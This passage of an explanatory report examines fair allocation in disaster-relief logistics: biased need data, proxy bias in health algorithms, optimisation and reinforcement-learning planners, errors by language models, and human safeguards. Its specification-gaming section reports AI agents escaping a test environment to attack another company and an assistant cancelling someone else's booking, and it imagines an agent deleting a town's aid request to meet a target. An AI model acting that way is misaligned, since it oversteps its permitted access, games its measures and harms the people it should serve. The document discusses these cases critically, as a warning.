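The solver allocates 46.2 loads each to A and B and 7.7 to C. Based on the recorded needs, every town has a fill rate of 77 per cent and the Gini coefficient is zero. The plan delivers all 100 loads and leaves 111 truck-hours unused. With the correct figure for C, each town would get 26.7 loads, the fill rate would be 44 per cent, and 20 loads would stay in the depot. The error makes the plan look better on fill rate and loads delivered, but C gets only 13 per cent of what it needs.

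Other rules have the same problem. A guarantee of 30 per cent of recorded need entitles C to 3 loads, when 30 per cent of its actual need would be 18. Ranking C first gives it at most 10 loads, because the solver never sends a town more than its recorded need. If the objective includes deprivation costs and the agency has counted only a sixth of C's people, the total leaves out the suffering of the other five-sixths.

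### From the disaster to the number

The first information about need usually comes from mayors, clinics, aid workers and journalists. Reporting requires electricity, a signal and time to call, so the worst-hit places are often the least able to do it. If a town can't report, its database entry stays blank, and software that treats a blank as zero need will send it nothing. The town may also drop out of the fairness measure, because its fill rate would be zero divided by zero.

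Filling the blank with the average of the towns that reported is safer, but the result is probably still too low. Suppose an earthquake severely damages 20 of a region's 100 towns, and communications fail in 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others. Then 16 of the 24 silent towns are severely damaged, compared with only 4 of the 76 that report. Silence is therefore a sign of damage, although a weaker one where a single broken cable can cut off a whole province.

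Satellite images can show damage in a town from which no reports have arrived. Analysts compare pictures from before and after the disaster and mark the buildings that have collapsed. Clouds can hide the ground after a storm, and a picture of an intact roof does not show a cracked wall or a contaminated well. Someone also has to estimate how many litres of water are needed from the number of damaged buildings, usually by assuming a number of people per house. This undercounts people where families share a house and misses those who had no house. Drones take sharper pictures, but Hakimifar and colleagues note that interviews are an essential part of assessing needs.

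Mobile operators can count the phones connected to each mast, which helps to show where people have gone. The count leaves out young children and anyone who has no phone or cannot charge it. If the mast in C loses power, every phone there disappears from the data, and the town can look as if its residents have left.

A census or an aid register is a useful fallback because it still lists C when C's masts are down. But it leaves out migrants without papers and people who arrived after the count, and it records displaced families where they used to live. People can also drop out of a register after joining it, as happened to the Rohingya man who could not update his biometric record.

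Agencies also rely on requests from local officials and partner organisations, which favours places where somebody knows whom to ask and trusts them enough to ask. A town that expects its request to be cut may ask for more than it needs. If A requested 120 loads and the agency accepted all three towns' figures, equal fill rates would give A 48 loads and the other two 24 each. Halving every request to correct for this would leave the shares the same, so A would still gain by exaggerating.

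Combining sources helps most when they fail for different reasons. A power cut in C can remove it from the reports, the phone data and the requests at once, so their agreement would not be evidence that C needs little.

### Past spending as a measure of illness

A complete and accurate record can still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), the health researcher Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial program that US hospitals used to select patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied programs like it to roughly 200 million people a year.

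The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and hospitals used that prediction as a proxy for need. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically for enrolment. The hospital referred those between the 55th and 97th percentiles to their doctors, who considered whether enrolment would help.

The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their diagnoses and test results. Among patients scoring at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Yet Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains that Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. The program predicted cost well, but hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients,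 partly because Black patients had less access to care.

A simple comparison of average costs would have missed this. According to the paper's full text, reprinted in a course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, care for Black patients cost 12 per cent more on average ($8,442 a year compared with $7,540), but they had 58 per cent more active illnesses. They made fewer outpatient visits and almost twice as many emergency visits.

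To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The program's manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new version that predicted a combination of cost and illness. Chicago Booth says this reduced the bias by 86 per cent, while Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives 84 per cent.

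New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the program. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that they told Optum to stop using it or provide evidence against the findings. UnitedHealth replied that the study had confirmed that the model was highly predictive of cost, but the complaint was that cost was the wrong thing to predict. The company also said that doctors' knowledge of their patients mattered most in selection, and doctors did have a say below the 97th percentile.

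### Past deliveries as a measure of need

Past orders and deliveries could mislead a relief agency in the same way, because they depend on access and money as well as need. Suppose the depot sent 40, 40 and 20 loads to A, B and C last month, when water was scarce and C's road was bad. This month the road is open and the depot has 180 loads, enough for everyone. If the agency uses last month's deliveries as its estimate of need, it will send 40, 40 and 20 again. Its records will list every town as fully supplied, while 80 loads remain in the depot.

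Checking the forecast against later deliveries would not reveal the mistake. The forecast for C is 20 loads, so the agency sends 20, and the forecast matches the deliveries exactly. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias because they had diagnoses as well as bills. An agency similarly needs evidence of need that doesn't come from its own deliveries, such as a survey of how much water households have.

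Finding a less biased measure of need may not require a large survey. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a tool called AEquity on the same health-cost problem. Using data from 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of what was available, the tool compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic illnesses as prediction targets. The study reports that such small samples were enough to identify the least biased target. Relief agencies would find this harder to do, because their sample would have to include places they can't easily reach.

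The inputs to a forecast matter too. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the health-care case to study how the choice of risk factors affects which patients a program identifies. In relief, adding road conditions to a forecast trained on past deliveries would probably make it more accurate, but it would also predict even less for C whenever the road was closed.

### Visiting a fair selection of communities

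Sending someone to C would correct the figure of 10 loads. Using one of the depot's trucks for the trip would take 12 truck-hours and lower each town's equal share from 26.7 loads to 26. Without the visit, C would get 7.7 loads.

With hundreds of communities, teams can't visit them all in the first days. They choose a sample that lets them compare groups such as displaced people, returnees and host communities. Hakimifar and colleagues build on a 2017 model by Balcik that chooses the sites and the routes together. Each site has certain characteristics, and for each characteristic the model calculates a visit rate:

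visit rate = visited sites with the characteristic ÷ all sites with the characteristic

Balcik's model applies the max-min rule to these rates within a time limit. If several plans have the same lowest rate, it picks the quickest. Hakimifar and colleagues object that this discourages useful extra visits, since every visit takes time. Their version breaks ties by comparing the next-lowest rates (a lexicographic max-min rule). It treats total travel time as a separate goal and gives planners a range of trade-offs between the rates and travel time.

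Finding an exact solution would take too long for large problems, so the researchers use a heuristic. It keeps a set of plans, none of which is beaten by another on both goals. At each step it picks one plan, removes up to 30 per cent of the sites, and adds sites back in ways that either save time or raise the lowest visit rates.

They tested the method on 48 artificial cases with 25 to 100 sites, 12 characteristics and two to six teams. In one case with 50 sites and three teams, they found 22 plans with the same lowest visit rate of 57 per cent. The table shows two of these plans, and the first matches the best result from Balcik's model.

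| | Total travel time | Lowest rate | Second-lowest rate | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier best plan | 10.8 | 57% | 64% | 70% |
| Longer plan | 11.9 | 57% | 73% | 77% |

Ten per cent more travel time therefore raised the average visit rate by 7 percentage points, although the two plans would have scored equally under the max-min rule alone. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how urgent the decisions are. Hakimifar and colleagues cite an assessment in Haiti that could have produced better data with more time, but relief workers needed the data sooner.

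A sample that is fair between groups can still miss the places that are cut off. Suppose ten sites house displaced people and three of them lie behind a landslide. Teams could visit six of the other seven and report a visit rate of 60 per cent for displaced people without learning anything about the three. The model also aims to reduce travel time, which favours this selection. Planners can prevent it by treating "no contact since the disaster" as a separate characteristic, so that the lowest visit rate is zero for any plan that visits none of the sites without contact.

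### Planning for several possible needs

If nobody can reach C before the trucks leave, the agency can plan for more than one possible level of need. Suppose it thinks C is equally likely to need 10 loads or 60. The table shows the plan with equal fill rates for each of three figures the agency might enter for C's need.

| Need entered for C | A | B | C | C's fill rate if it needs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
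| 10 (as reported) | 46.2 | 46.2 | 7.7 | 13% |
| 35 (average) | 36.9 | 36.9 | 21.5 | 36% |
| 60 (worst case) | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 44% |

Entering the average gives C almost three times as much as entering the reported figure, even though the average is certain to be wrong. Entering the worst case protects C best, but if C needs only 10 loads, A and B each lose about 20 loads for no benefit.

Stochastic programming accounts for such possibilities by giving each scenario a probability and finding the plan with the best expected result. *The stochastic location-routing problem with parallel truck-drone operations for humanitarian aid delivery* (2025) does this for many disaster scenarios, using the 2011 Van earthquake in Turkey as a case study. It finds benefits in using trucks and drones together and stresses the need to account for uncertainty before a disaster.

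The choice of objective still matters. If the objective is to maximise the expected amount of need met, each load to C beyond the tenth counts as half a load, because it has a one-in-two chance of being needed, while a load to B, where the need is certain, counts in full. The solver would therefore never send C more than 10 loads. Considering many scenarios can disadvantage a place whose need is uncertain, unless the objective also protects the worst-served places.

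Robust optimisation plans for the worst case instead and needs no probabilities. *A Robust Optimization Framework for Two-Echelon Vehicle and UAV Routing* (2022) applies this to trucks that carry drones to a stopping point, from which the drones deliver aid. For a given set of routes, its algorithm searches for the pattern of demand that would cause the most trouble, then uses that pattern to improve the plan. Relief organisations that want a goal such as equity have to add it themselves.

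*Computational Approaches for Solving Two-Echelon Vehicle and UAV Routing Problems* (2020) plans routes for "hotspot" drones as well as delivery drones. A hotspot drone could provide a mobile signal for people in C to report their own needs, which would address the cause of the uncertainty. The paper notes that weather significantly affects drones, so they may be least reliable just after a storm.

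### Waiting for a better forecast

Storms give some warning, so an agency can send supplies before it knows exactly where they will be needed. Waiting improves the forecast but leaves less time to deliver them. Kilb, Bienstock and Newman (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization*, study this choice using Typhoon Noru, which hit the Philippines in September 2022. Between 49 hours and 1 hour before landfall, the predicted landfall point moved by about 70 miles, and the area where the storm might arrive narrowed from roughly 220 miles wide to 110.

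Their method first finds the best places to store supplies if the most likely forecast is correct. It then keeps those stocks fixed and calculates how well they would serve people for each of five possible landfall locations. It weights the results by the forecast probabilities at each possible dispatch time. The table gives the results for water from the United States, which takes 24 hours to reach the storage sites.

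| Dispatch (hours before landfall) | Expected time to finish deliveries (hours) | Late arrival (hours) | Expected unmet need | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 106 | 0 | 29% | 135 |
| 37 | 98 | 0 | 28% | 127 |
| 25 | 75 | 0 | 20% | 96 |
| 13 | 71 | 11 | 15% | 97 |
| 1 | 66 | 23 | 9% | 98 |

A lower score is better, so the model recommends sending the water 25 hours before landfall. Shelter supplies from Australia need only 12 hours, and it is better to wait until 13 hours before landfall to send them.

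The recommendation for water is fragile because the score treats one hour as equivalent to one percentage point of unmet need. If each percentage point counted as two hours, dispatching 1 hour before landfall would score 107 and dispatching 25 hours before would score 115, so the lower score would favour waiting. Kilb and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is subjective and recommend showing decision-makers the options. The case against very early dispatch is much stronger, because sending the water 25 hours before landfall is better on both measures than sending it 37 or 49 hours before.

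A better storm forecast also improves only part of the need data. The study covers 32 cities and towns and assumes that need is proportional to census population, so a town of concrete houses and an equally populous town of tin-roofed shacks have the same estimated need, however accurate the forecast.

Kilb and colleagues also point out that an expected value is a good guide when good and bad results balance out over many attempts, but large disasters are too rare for this. They therefore switch to a robust method for the final stage, in which trucks take supplies to each town on roads that may fail. One program plans the quickest deliveries, and a second finds the roads that carry the most trucks and adds a penalty to them. The first program then plans again, which moves some traffic onto other roads.

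After three rounds, traffic on the main corridor north of Manila fell from 109 trucks to 38, and the busiest single road carried 22 trucks instead of 31. Early deliveries were slower, but both plans completed about 90 per cent of deliveries within 350 to 400 minutes. In both plans, the last deliveries went to remote places such as Gabaldon, which have few alternative roads. Spreading out the trucks protects deliveries to most towns from a blocked highway but does little for a town with only one road.

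### False information

Some need data are wrong because people spread false claims. A rumour that C has already received water could lead an agency to lower its estimate of C's need, and a rumour of looting could keep trucks away. Software that discards suspicious reports might also reject C's only genuine request.

*Multi-objective optimization of a truck–drone delivery system* (March 2026) presents a model for planning deliveries by truck and drone when roads are damaged and information is uncertain. The model does not identify disinformation, and it keeps every community in the plan. It prioritises communities using the Social Vulnerability Index, a US measure based on factors such as poverty and housing. It seeks to minimise both the total travel distance and the gap between the first and last deliveries.

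The researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters plans and keeps the better ones. It took much less computing time than an exact method, especially for larger problems, and its plans came within 3 to 10 per cent of the Pareto frontier. They applied the model to an urban flood in Hoboken, New Jersey, and a rural disaster in Hopkins County, Kentucky.

Keeping every community in the plan is a sensible precaution, because wrongly removing a town does far more harm than making one unnecessary stop. A small gap between deliveries is a weaker protection because everybody may still wait a long time, as with the three villages along one road. The vulnerability index describes communities before the disaster, so neither rumours nor accurate news can change a town's priority. A prosperous district where the flood destroyed every house would keep its low priority until someone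 updated the weights.

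## Planners that learn and language models that write the plan

The optimisers described so far, including WFP's Optimus, work from a formula that people can read. If town C gets no water, staff can check the objective, the constraints and the need data to find out why. This is harder with two newer kinds of system. One learns to plan by trial and error in a simulation. The other is a language model, which either turns a written request into a program for a solver or writes the plan itself.

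### How a reward becomes a habit

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act in a simulation and scoring the results. At each step the program receives information such as stock levels and requests, chooses an action, and gets a number known as the reward. Training adjusts the policy, the program's rule for choosing actions, to make the total reward as large as possible. Later rewards usually count for less:

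total = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 per day, a penalty of 100 that arrives five days later counts as 59, so a planner can undervalue harm that builds up slowly.

The reward takes the place of the objective function. This invented one is for the three-town example:

reward = loads delivered − 0.1 × truck-hours + lowest fill rate

The last term should protect the worst-served town, but its strength depends on whether the designer enters the fill rate as a fraction (0 to 1) or a percentage (0 to 100).

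| Loads to A, B and C | Truck-hours | Reward with a fraction | Reward with a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 40, 0 | 280 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| 53.3, 23.3, 23.3 | 480 | 52.4 | 90.9 |

If the designer enters the lowest fill rate as a fraction, the term is too small to change the plan. Moving one load from B to C takes 8 more truck-hours, which lowers the reward by 0.8, while the rise in the lowest fill rate raises it by less than 0.02. Early in training, the program tries many plans at random, including some that send water to C. These plans score worse, so training makes them rarer until they almost disappear.

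A solver with the same faulty formula would also skip C, but staff could correct the formula and rerun the solver within minutes. A trained planner has to be retrained, and its operators may have only the finished policy. This is usually a neural network with thousands or millions of numbers, and operators cannot tell from them where the mistake was.

A learned planner may also keep skipping C after the road improves. Suppose engineers repair the road and cut the round trip from 12 hours to 3. A solver given the new travel time would immediately send C 40 loads. A planner trained only on days when the road was bad may not adjust, and it cannot respond to the repair if travel times are not among its inputs. Training on many different road conditions reduces this problem but does not correct the reward.

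### A relief network trained in simulation

Jin (2025), in *Designing an efficient and equitable humanitarian supply chain dynamically via reinforcement learning*, trained a planner for a network with 15 possible collection centres, 5 possible warehouses and 10 places in need. At each of 100 time steps, the planner decides which centres and warehouses to open or close. The training method was proximal policy optimisation, which makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected but limits how much the policy changes in one update. The reward is:

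reward = log(1 + value of demand met) − log(1 + cost)

The first term is the total market value of the relief kits that meet a need. Cost includes opening sites, transport, a penalty when a warehouse's incoming and outgoing goods don't match, and a penalty for switching sites on or off.

The reward is the difference of two logarithms, so it depends on the ratio of value to cost. Suppose the open sites meet demand worth 1,000 at a cost of 500, for a reward of 0.69. Opening a remote site would meet another 100 of demand at a cost of 80. The extra deliveries are worth more than they cost, but they lower the ratio. The reward falls to 0.64, so the planner learns to leave the site closed.

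The reward has no separate term for equity. Jin uses the average fill rate to represent both efficiency and equity, but an average of 90 per cent could mean that every place gets 90 per cent of what it needs, or that nine places out of ten get everything they need and the tenth gets nothing. The planner doesn't decide how to divide supplies between places. The simulation draws those amounts at random and scales them down if a place would receive more than it needs. Any fairness in the division therefore comes mainly from the random draw, although the choice of sites affects how much there is to divide.

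The planner learned to raise its reward. With one kind of simulated demand, the average reward rose from 2.12 in the first ten training episodes to 2.60 in the last ten. But a high reward is a poor guide to how well people are served. In a test with only 5 collection centres, 10 warehouses and 15 places in need, the reward stayed at 2.85 while the average fill rate remained below about 75 per cent. Another test had plenty of supply and an average fill rate of about 98.5 per cent, but its final reward was only 2.26. The two tests used different networks with different costs, so the planner did not choose poor service over good service.

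Jin compared the planner with two established search methods, particle swarm optimisation and a genetic algorithm called NSGA-II. The trained planner had the highest average fill rate, and Jin reasonably prefers it because it met more need. But NSGA-II spent less and so earned a slightly higher total reward, which the planner was trained to maximise. The planner's higher fill rate may therefore be a side effect of the training method, and a more thorough search for reward could remove that advantage.

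The study generated all demand from random formulas, assumed that every delivery arrived immediately, and evaluated each method in a single run. It did not include other reinforcement-learning methods or an exact solver. It shows that a program can learn to operate a simulated network, but not that the program would work after a real disaster.

Other designers have included harm to recipients in the reward. *Recent Advances in Disaster Emergency Response Planning* describes a 2021 program by Yu and colleagues that balances delivery costs against penalties for deprivation, and *CoRe-MARL* (2026) notes that the program estimates the costs of efficiency, effectiveness and equity separately. The learned planner with drones in van Steenbergen and colleagues' Nepal simulation shows that learning does not have to lead to neglect, but the reward has to include what happens to people who wait.

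### Turning a written request into a model

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that can write prose and computer code. To plan deliveries from a written request, it identifies the decision variables, writes the objective and constraints as code, and passes the code to a solver such as Gurobi. The solver finds the best plan under the coded objective and constraints, even if they don't match the request.

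Suppose a logistics officer asks for all 100 loads to go out with as little truck time as possible, lists the three towns' needs and travel times, and adds, "Oh, and the ministry has promised that nobody will get less than 30 per cent." The promise should become a minimum of 18 loads per town, which gives a plan of 60, 22 and 18 loads and takes 424 truck-hours. If the language model leaves it out, the plan is 60, 40 and 0 loads and looks more efficient because it takes only 280 truck-hours. The solver reports either plan as optimal.

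Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Opti-Agent-Bench*, give a similar example from a factory, where a manager mentions at the end that inspectors can process only 200 metres of material per shift. They argue that older tests are too easy because phrases such as "subject to capacity constraints" reveal the structure of the problem. Their tasks use everyday business language, and they identify omitted constraints as one of the main failures. They also cite MIPLIB-NL, a benchmark built from industrial problems, on which specially trained models scored at most 5.5 per cent after scoring 80 to 95 per cent on older tests. Modelling mistakes, such as missing constraints, made up 48.3 per cent of the errors.

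In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 484 problems to 13 language models and collected 6,292 formulations. Experts in operations research checked every formulation. Some had more than one kind of error.

| Part with an error | Formulations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decision variables | 1,126 | 18% |
| Solver code that does not match the formulation | 675 | 11% |
| Constraints | 571 | 9% |
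| Objective | 92 | 1.5% |

The models made far more mistakes in the constraints than in the objective. This matters for relief because a constraint is often all that ensures a remote town gets supplies when the objective considers only cost. The experts' list of possible errors includes leaving out a default business rule and turning a strict constraint into a preference. Many of the problems were simple exercises, so the error rate could be higher for a long, informal request. Newer models may make fewer mistakes.

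Checking the final answer often fails to reveal a missing constraint. If the depot had 180 loads and 1,080 truck-hours, every town would get its full 60 loads with or without the guarantee, so omitting it would have no effect until the first shortage. Li and colleagues found that, for some models, up to 31.1 per cent of the formulations that reached the correct optimal value still contained an error. Refai and Ahmed (2025), in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, describe an aircraft-assignment problem in which a model reached the best possible value with only half of the constraints right. Its omissions included the capacity limits.

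Leaving out a constraint, such as the 30 per cent guarantee, doesn't usually make the code crash either. *NLData2Opt* (2026) reports that more programs run successfully than reach the correct objective value, because many contain errors of meaning. According to *Opt-Verifier* (2026), language models can find errors in solver code but rarely in the formulation behind it, and existing systems typically start debugging only when the code fails to run.

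### Asking for the plan directly

A user can also skip the solver and ask a language model for the plan itself. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026), a test by a company research team, gave six leading models 200 fully specified problems and checked each answer against every constraint. The best model satisfied all the constraints in 65 per cent of cases. No model satisfied them all and also came within 0.1 per cent of the best possible value in more than 30.5 per cent of cases.

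The permissible plans reached 89 to 96 per cent of the best value on average. On average, the models satisfied every constraint in 79 per cent of order-fulfilment problems, which most resemble dividing stock between towns, but in less than 1 per cent of crew-assignment problems. The models date from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones have appeared since. A solver would still be the safer choice for a problem like that of the three towns, because it either satisfies every constraint it is given or reports that no plan can.

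### Language models that run supply chains

Some experiments let language models make a series of decisions instead of writing one plan. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues used the Beer Game in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026). In this classroom exercise, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order. Orders and shipments take time to arrive, and only the retailer sees customer demand. Small changes in demand can therefore grow into large swings in orders further up the chain, a pattern called the bullwhip effect. The players try to minimise the total cost of holding stock and filling orders late.

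The researchers put a separate language-model agent in each role and compared the results with those of teams drawn from more than 100 students. The best set-up cut average costs by up to 80 per cent relative to the students. The choice of model mattered most. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini, for example, lowered costs by 70 per cent.

The agents were less reliable than this average suggests. For many of the older models, total cost varied across identical games by 13 to 46 per cent of the mean, and two models broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. Even when customer demand was the same, differences between runs grew over time and further up the chain. In a relief operation, two runs of the same system on the same morning could send C very different amounts of water. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also used the Beer Game and found that language-model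 agents made more stable decisions than people, so instability may depend on the model and the set-up. But its agents were short-sighted, which contributed to the bullwhip effect.

Long and colleagues improved the agents' performance with better prompts, shared data and a fixed budget that stopped an agent from placing a huge order in response to a shortage. Further training on simulated supply chains made the agents even more reliable. In disaster relief, a budget limit could cause harm, because an earthquake may justify an order many times larger than usual. The game also measures only cost, so success in it doesn't show whether an agent would serve a town that is expensive to supply.

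Experiments on dividing resources test that more directly. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the choices of language models and people in small allocation problems. Unlike people, the models mostly chose efficient divisions, even when the outcomes were very unequal. They rarely chose equal outcomes. A division is efficient in this sense if nobody can gain without someone else losing. The plan of 60, 40 and 0 loads is efficient because the depot is empty and any load for C has to come from A or B.

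Human choices are also an imperfect standard. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) cites evidence that people generally prefer stricter kinds of fairness but often struggle to tell them apart. None of these experiments involved disaster aid, and a model that favours efficiency in an abstract puzzle might act differently after reading that one town has no clean water.

### Meeting the score and missing the purpose

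Specification gaming means achieving the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Liming Zhu, a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes several recent cases. In one, OpenAI gave AI agents cybersecurity problems to solve. The agents broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and attacked another company that they inferred might hold the solutions. In another, a user asked an AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and the assistant cancelled someone else's booking.

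The gym case shows how an agent differs from a solver. A solver can change only its decision variables, such as the number of loads for each town, but an agent with access to an agency's computer systems may also be able to change the records. An agent told to fill 95 per cent of requests could raise its score by cancelling C's request or marking it as a duplicate. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result concerns objectives that leave out some goods, but here the agent can also alter the measurement.

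These incidents show that capable systems can find ways to reach a goal that their users did not intend, although none involved relief supplies and they don't show how often an agent in a depot would act this way. Zhu accepts that adding rules may help, but argues that nobody can predict every such way. The problem is much easier to recognise once a proposed plan includes the step of cancelling another person's booking.

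### Asking before solving

Language models could also prevent some mistakes that a solver would make without warning. Given the cost-only programme, a solver returns 60, 40 and 0. A language model could compare that plan with the officer's message, point out that the worst-hit town gets nothing, and ask whether the officer intended this. It could also use information that doesn't fit in a table of needs and travel times, such as a note that C's clinic has run out of clean water.

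In *SAILOR*, Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández (2026) built a system that asks narrower questions. It identifies numbers that the language model had to guess, such as a penalty for unmet demand, and asks the user for the correct values before returning a plan. In tests on 1,723 problems with some numbers hidden, it asked an average of 1.4 to 5.7 questions per problem, depending on the data set. The final objective value matched the correct one in 27.0 to 87.6 per cent of cases.

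The system gives priority to numbers that strongly affect the objective's value, but these may not be the numbers that decide who gets water. In the three-town example, raising a uniform penalty for unmet need from 10 to 1,000 truck-hours per load adds 79,200 to the objective's value without changing where any load goes. A 30 per cent guarantee adds only 144 but gives town C 18 loads. The question about the penalty would therefore seem far more important than the question about the guarantee.

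Sadeghi and colleagues found no clear benefit from ranking questions by their effect on the solver's result. Their system also cannot generally repair a missing constraint, so if the language model overlooked the ministry's promise, the system would have no number to ask about. The tests used a simulated user who always gave the exact value, but a relief planner asked to set a penalty for unmet need would first have to decide what it should be.

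## Safeguards in disaster logistics

When the software asks the user questions before it computes a plan, as in SAILOR, the user has one of several chances to catch a bad one. Others come when an agency or carrier tests the software or sets the constraints, before the trucks leave, and after the deliveries, when recipients complain. Later safeguards can draw on more information but leave less time to fix problems.

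### Replaying past disasters

To replay a past disaster, testers give the planner the stock levels, road reports and requests from that time, one day at a time, and hold back everything that staff learned later. They then compare each day's plan with the best estimate of need made afterwards.

In the three-town example, testers could find the fault without records of an earthquake, because the cost-only planner would leave B with nothing in any shortage before the disaster. They can also lengthen one road at a time and see that C's deliveries drop from 40 loads to none once the trip there takes longer than the 4-hour trip to B.

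Replaying days with ample stock and trucks would not reveal this, because every town would get its full 60 loads. Old records also tend to describe deliveries better than needs, so a planner that repeats past neglect of C will match those records well.

Most of the evidence for such tests comes from computed plans, such as those Fujitsu Consulting rejected. WFP's budget check on Optimus is also a kind of replay, but it tests costs and provides little information about who gets the food. These cases show that testing can expose neglect, but not how often a tested planner still fails in a real disaster.

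### Reporting results by area

Total coverage can be the same for the 60, 40 and 0 plan as for one that supplies all three towns, but reporting coverage by town shows that one town receives nothing.

Reporting areas that are too large can still hide unequal deliveries. If B and C belong to the same district, the report will show a fill rate of 33 per cent for the district but not that all the water went to B. Reports should use the smallest areas for which the agency has usable data and list the worst-served places by name.

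A report by town also fails if the need data are wrong, as they were in the plan with equal fill rates, which relied on C's request for 10 loads. Water per resident is a useful second measure because it doesn't depend on anyone's request. Suppose each town has 40,000 people and a truck carries 10,000 litres. Under that plan, A's 46.2 loads provide 11.6 litres per person, and C's 7.7 loads provide 1.9. A difference that large should prompt someone to check C's request, although it could be a false alarm if the population figure comes from an old census and most of C's residents have since left.

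### Sphere minimums as constraints

An agency can take its minimum guarantee from published standards instead of devising one during the disaster. Sphere (2025) bases its standards on the belief that people affected by disaster or conflict have a right to life with dignity, and therefore a right to assistance. The handbook's usual minimum for water is 15 litres per person per day for drinking and domestic hygiene, and the planning figure for food is 2,100 kilocalories per person per day.

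Each town has 40,000 people and each truck carries 10,000 litres, so 15 litres per person equals the 60 loads that each town needs. The depot has only 100 loads for all three towns, so a constraint requiring 15 litres per person in every town would make the problem infeasible.

Sphere's online handbook also includes an appendix on survival quantities of water. The usual figure for drinking and food alone is about 2.5 to 3 litres per person per day. At 3 litres, each town must get at least 12 loads, and a solver that still minimises truck time sends 60 loads to A, 28 to B and 12 to C, using 376 truck-hours. People in C then have enough to drink, but people in A get five times as much. An agency could keep the survival quantity as a constraint and supply the towns equally as it works towards a goal of 15 litres. With the trucks available, each town would then get 26.7 loads, or 6.7 litres per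 person.

A minimum based on population can also expose a mistake in the need data. Suppose the minimum for C is 12 loads, but someone has entered its need as 10, and the model never sends a town more than its recorded need. No plan can meet both limits, so the solver reports that the problem is infeasible. This is inconvenient during an emergency, but staff then have to look at the need figure.

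Food standards are harder to turn into a single number. A strict minimum of 2,100 kilocalories would have ruled out both the old and the new ration in Iraq, even for recipients who had other food. Sphere has separate standards for nutrition, food quality and acceptability, and targeting and delivery. A calorie constraint covers only part of the nutrition standards, and it can miss problems like those in Puerto Rico, where FEMA counted boxes of biscuits and sweets as meals.

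### Emergency rules and alarms

A commercial network can use its ordinary objective until a government declares a disaster, then switch to emergency rules. These rules might keep emergency stock inside the affected region, use data on need instead of order forecasts, and apply the survival minimum. This should prevent failures like the halt in commercial deliveries after the Tohoku tsunami.

The switch depends on the government's disaster declaration, which may come late or draw the boundary in the wrong place. If C lies just outside the boundary, the ordinary rules still apply there. The software could also react to closed roads and a sudden fall in orders, though a public holiday might look similar. Companies should also rehearse the switch, because software that runs only once every few years may depend on telephone numbers and passwords that no longer work.

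An alarm can warn staff when a stricken area's fill rate falls below a set level, such as 30 per cent. It is much more useful if it checks planned deliveries before the trucks leave, because if it checked only completed deliveries, staff would learn about C after the water had gone elsewhere.

Fill-rate alarms can fail if the recorded need falls along with deliveries. Under the forecasting rule described earlier, the estimate of C's need shrinks every day once its orders stop. If the depot delivers the forecast amount each day, the recorded fill rate stays at 100 per cent. A second alarm, triggered by any large fall in the amount delivered, would go off on the first day. It would also sometimes go off for harmless reasons, and staff who get too many false alarms will start to ignore them.

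### Human approval and faulty recommendations

An agency can require a person to approve large diversions, such as any plan that moves more than 10 loads of emergency stock out of a stricken region in a day. A planner could still move 9 loads a day, or 63 in a week, without approval, so the rule also needs a limit on the running total.

Approval helps only if the approver notices what is wrong and feels able to refuse. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's advice. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid did worse at monitoring. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

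*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) describes an experiment in which 27 pilots flew simulated approaches under time pressure while ice formed on the aircraft. Accurate advice improved their performance, but with inaccurate advice they did worse than pilots who had no aid. Inaccurate advice was particularly harmful when the display showed which actions to take instead of the state of the aircraft.

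The two experiments give reason to doubt that an approval step alone will catch most errors, although neither involved relief work and logisticians usually have more time than a pilot in icing conditions. They also suggest that a screen showing that C needs 60 loads and will get none would work better than one recommending a plan that saves 200 truck-hours. The number of decisions also matters, since a reviewer with half an hour for 200 diversions has nine seconds for each.

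Mukherjee describes how WFP's communications staff review and approve AI-drafted press releases. A press officer can judge the whole text by reading it. A delivery plan is harder to review because a logistician who sees only a list of deliveries can't tell whether the program left out a constraint.

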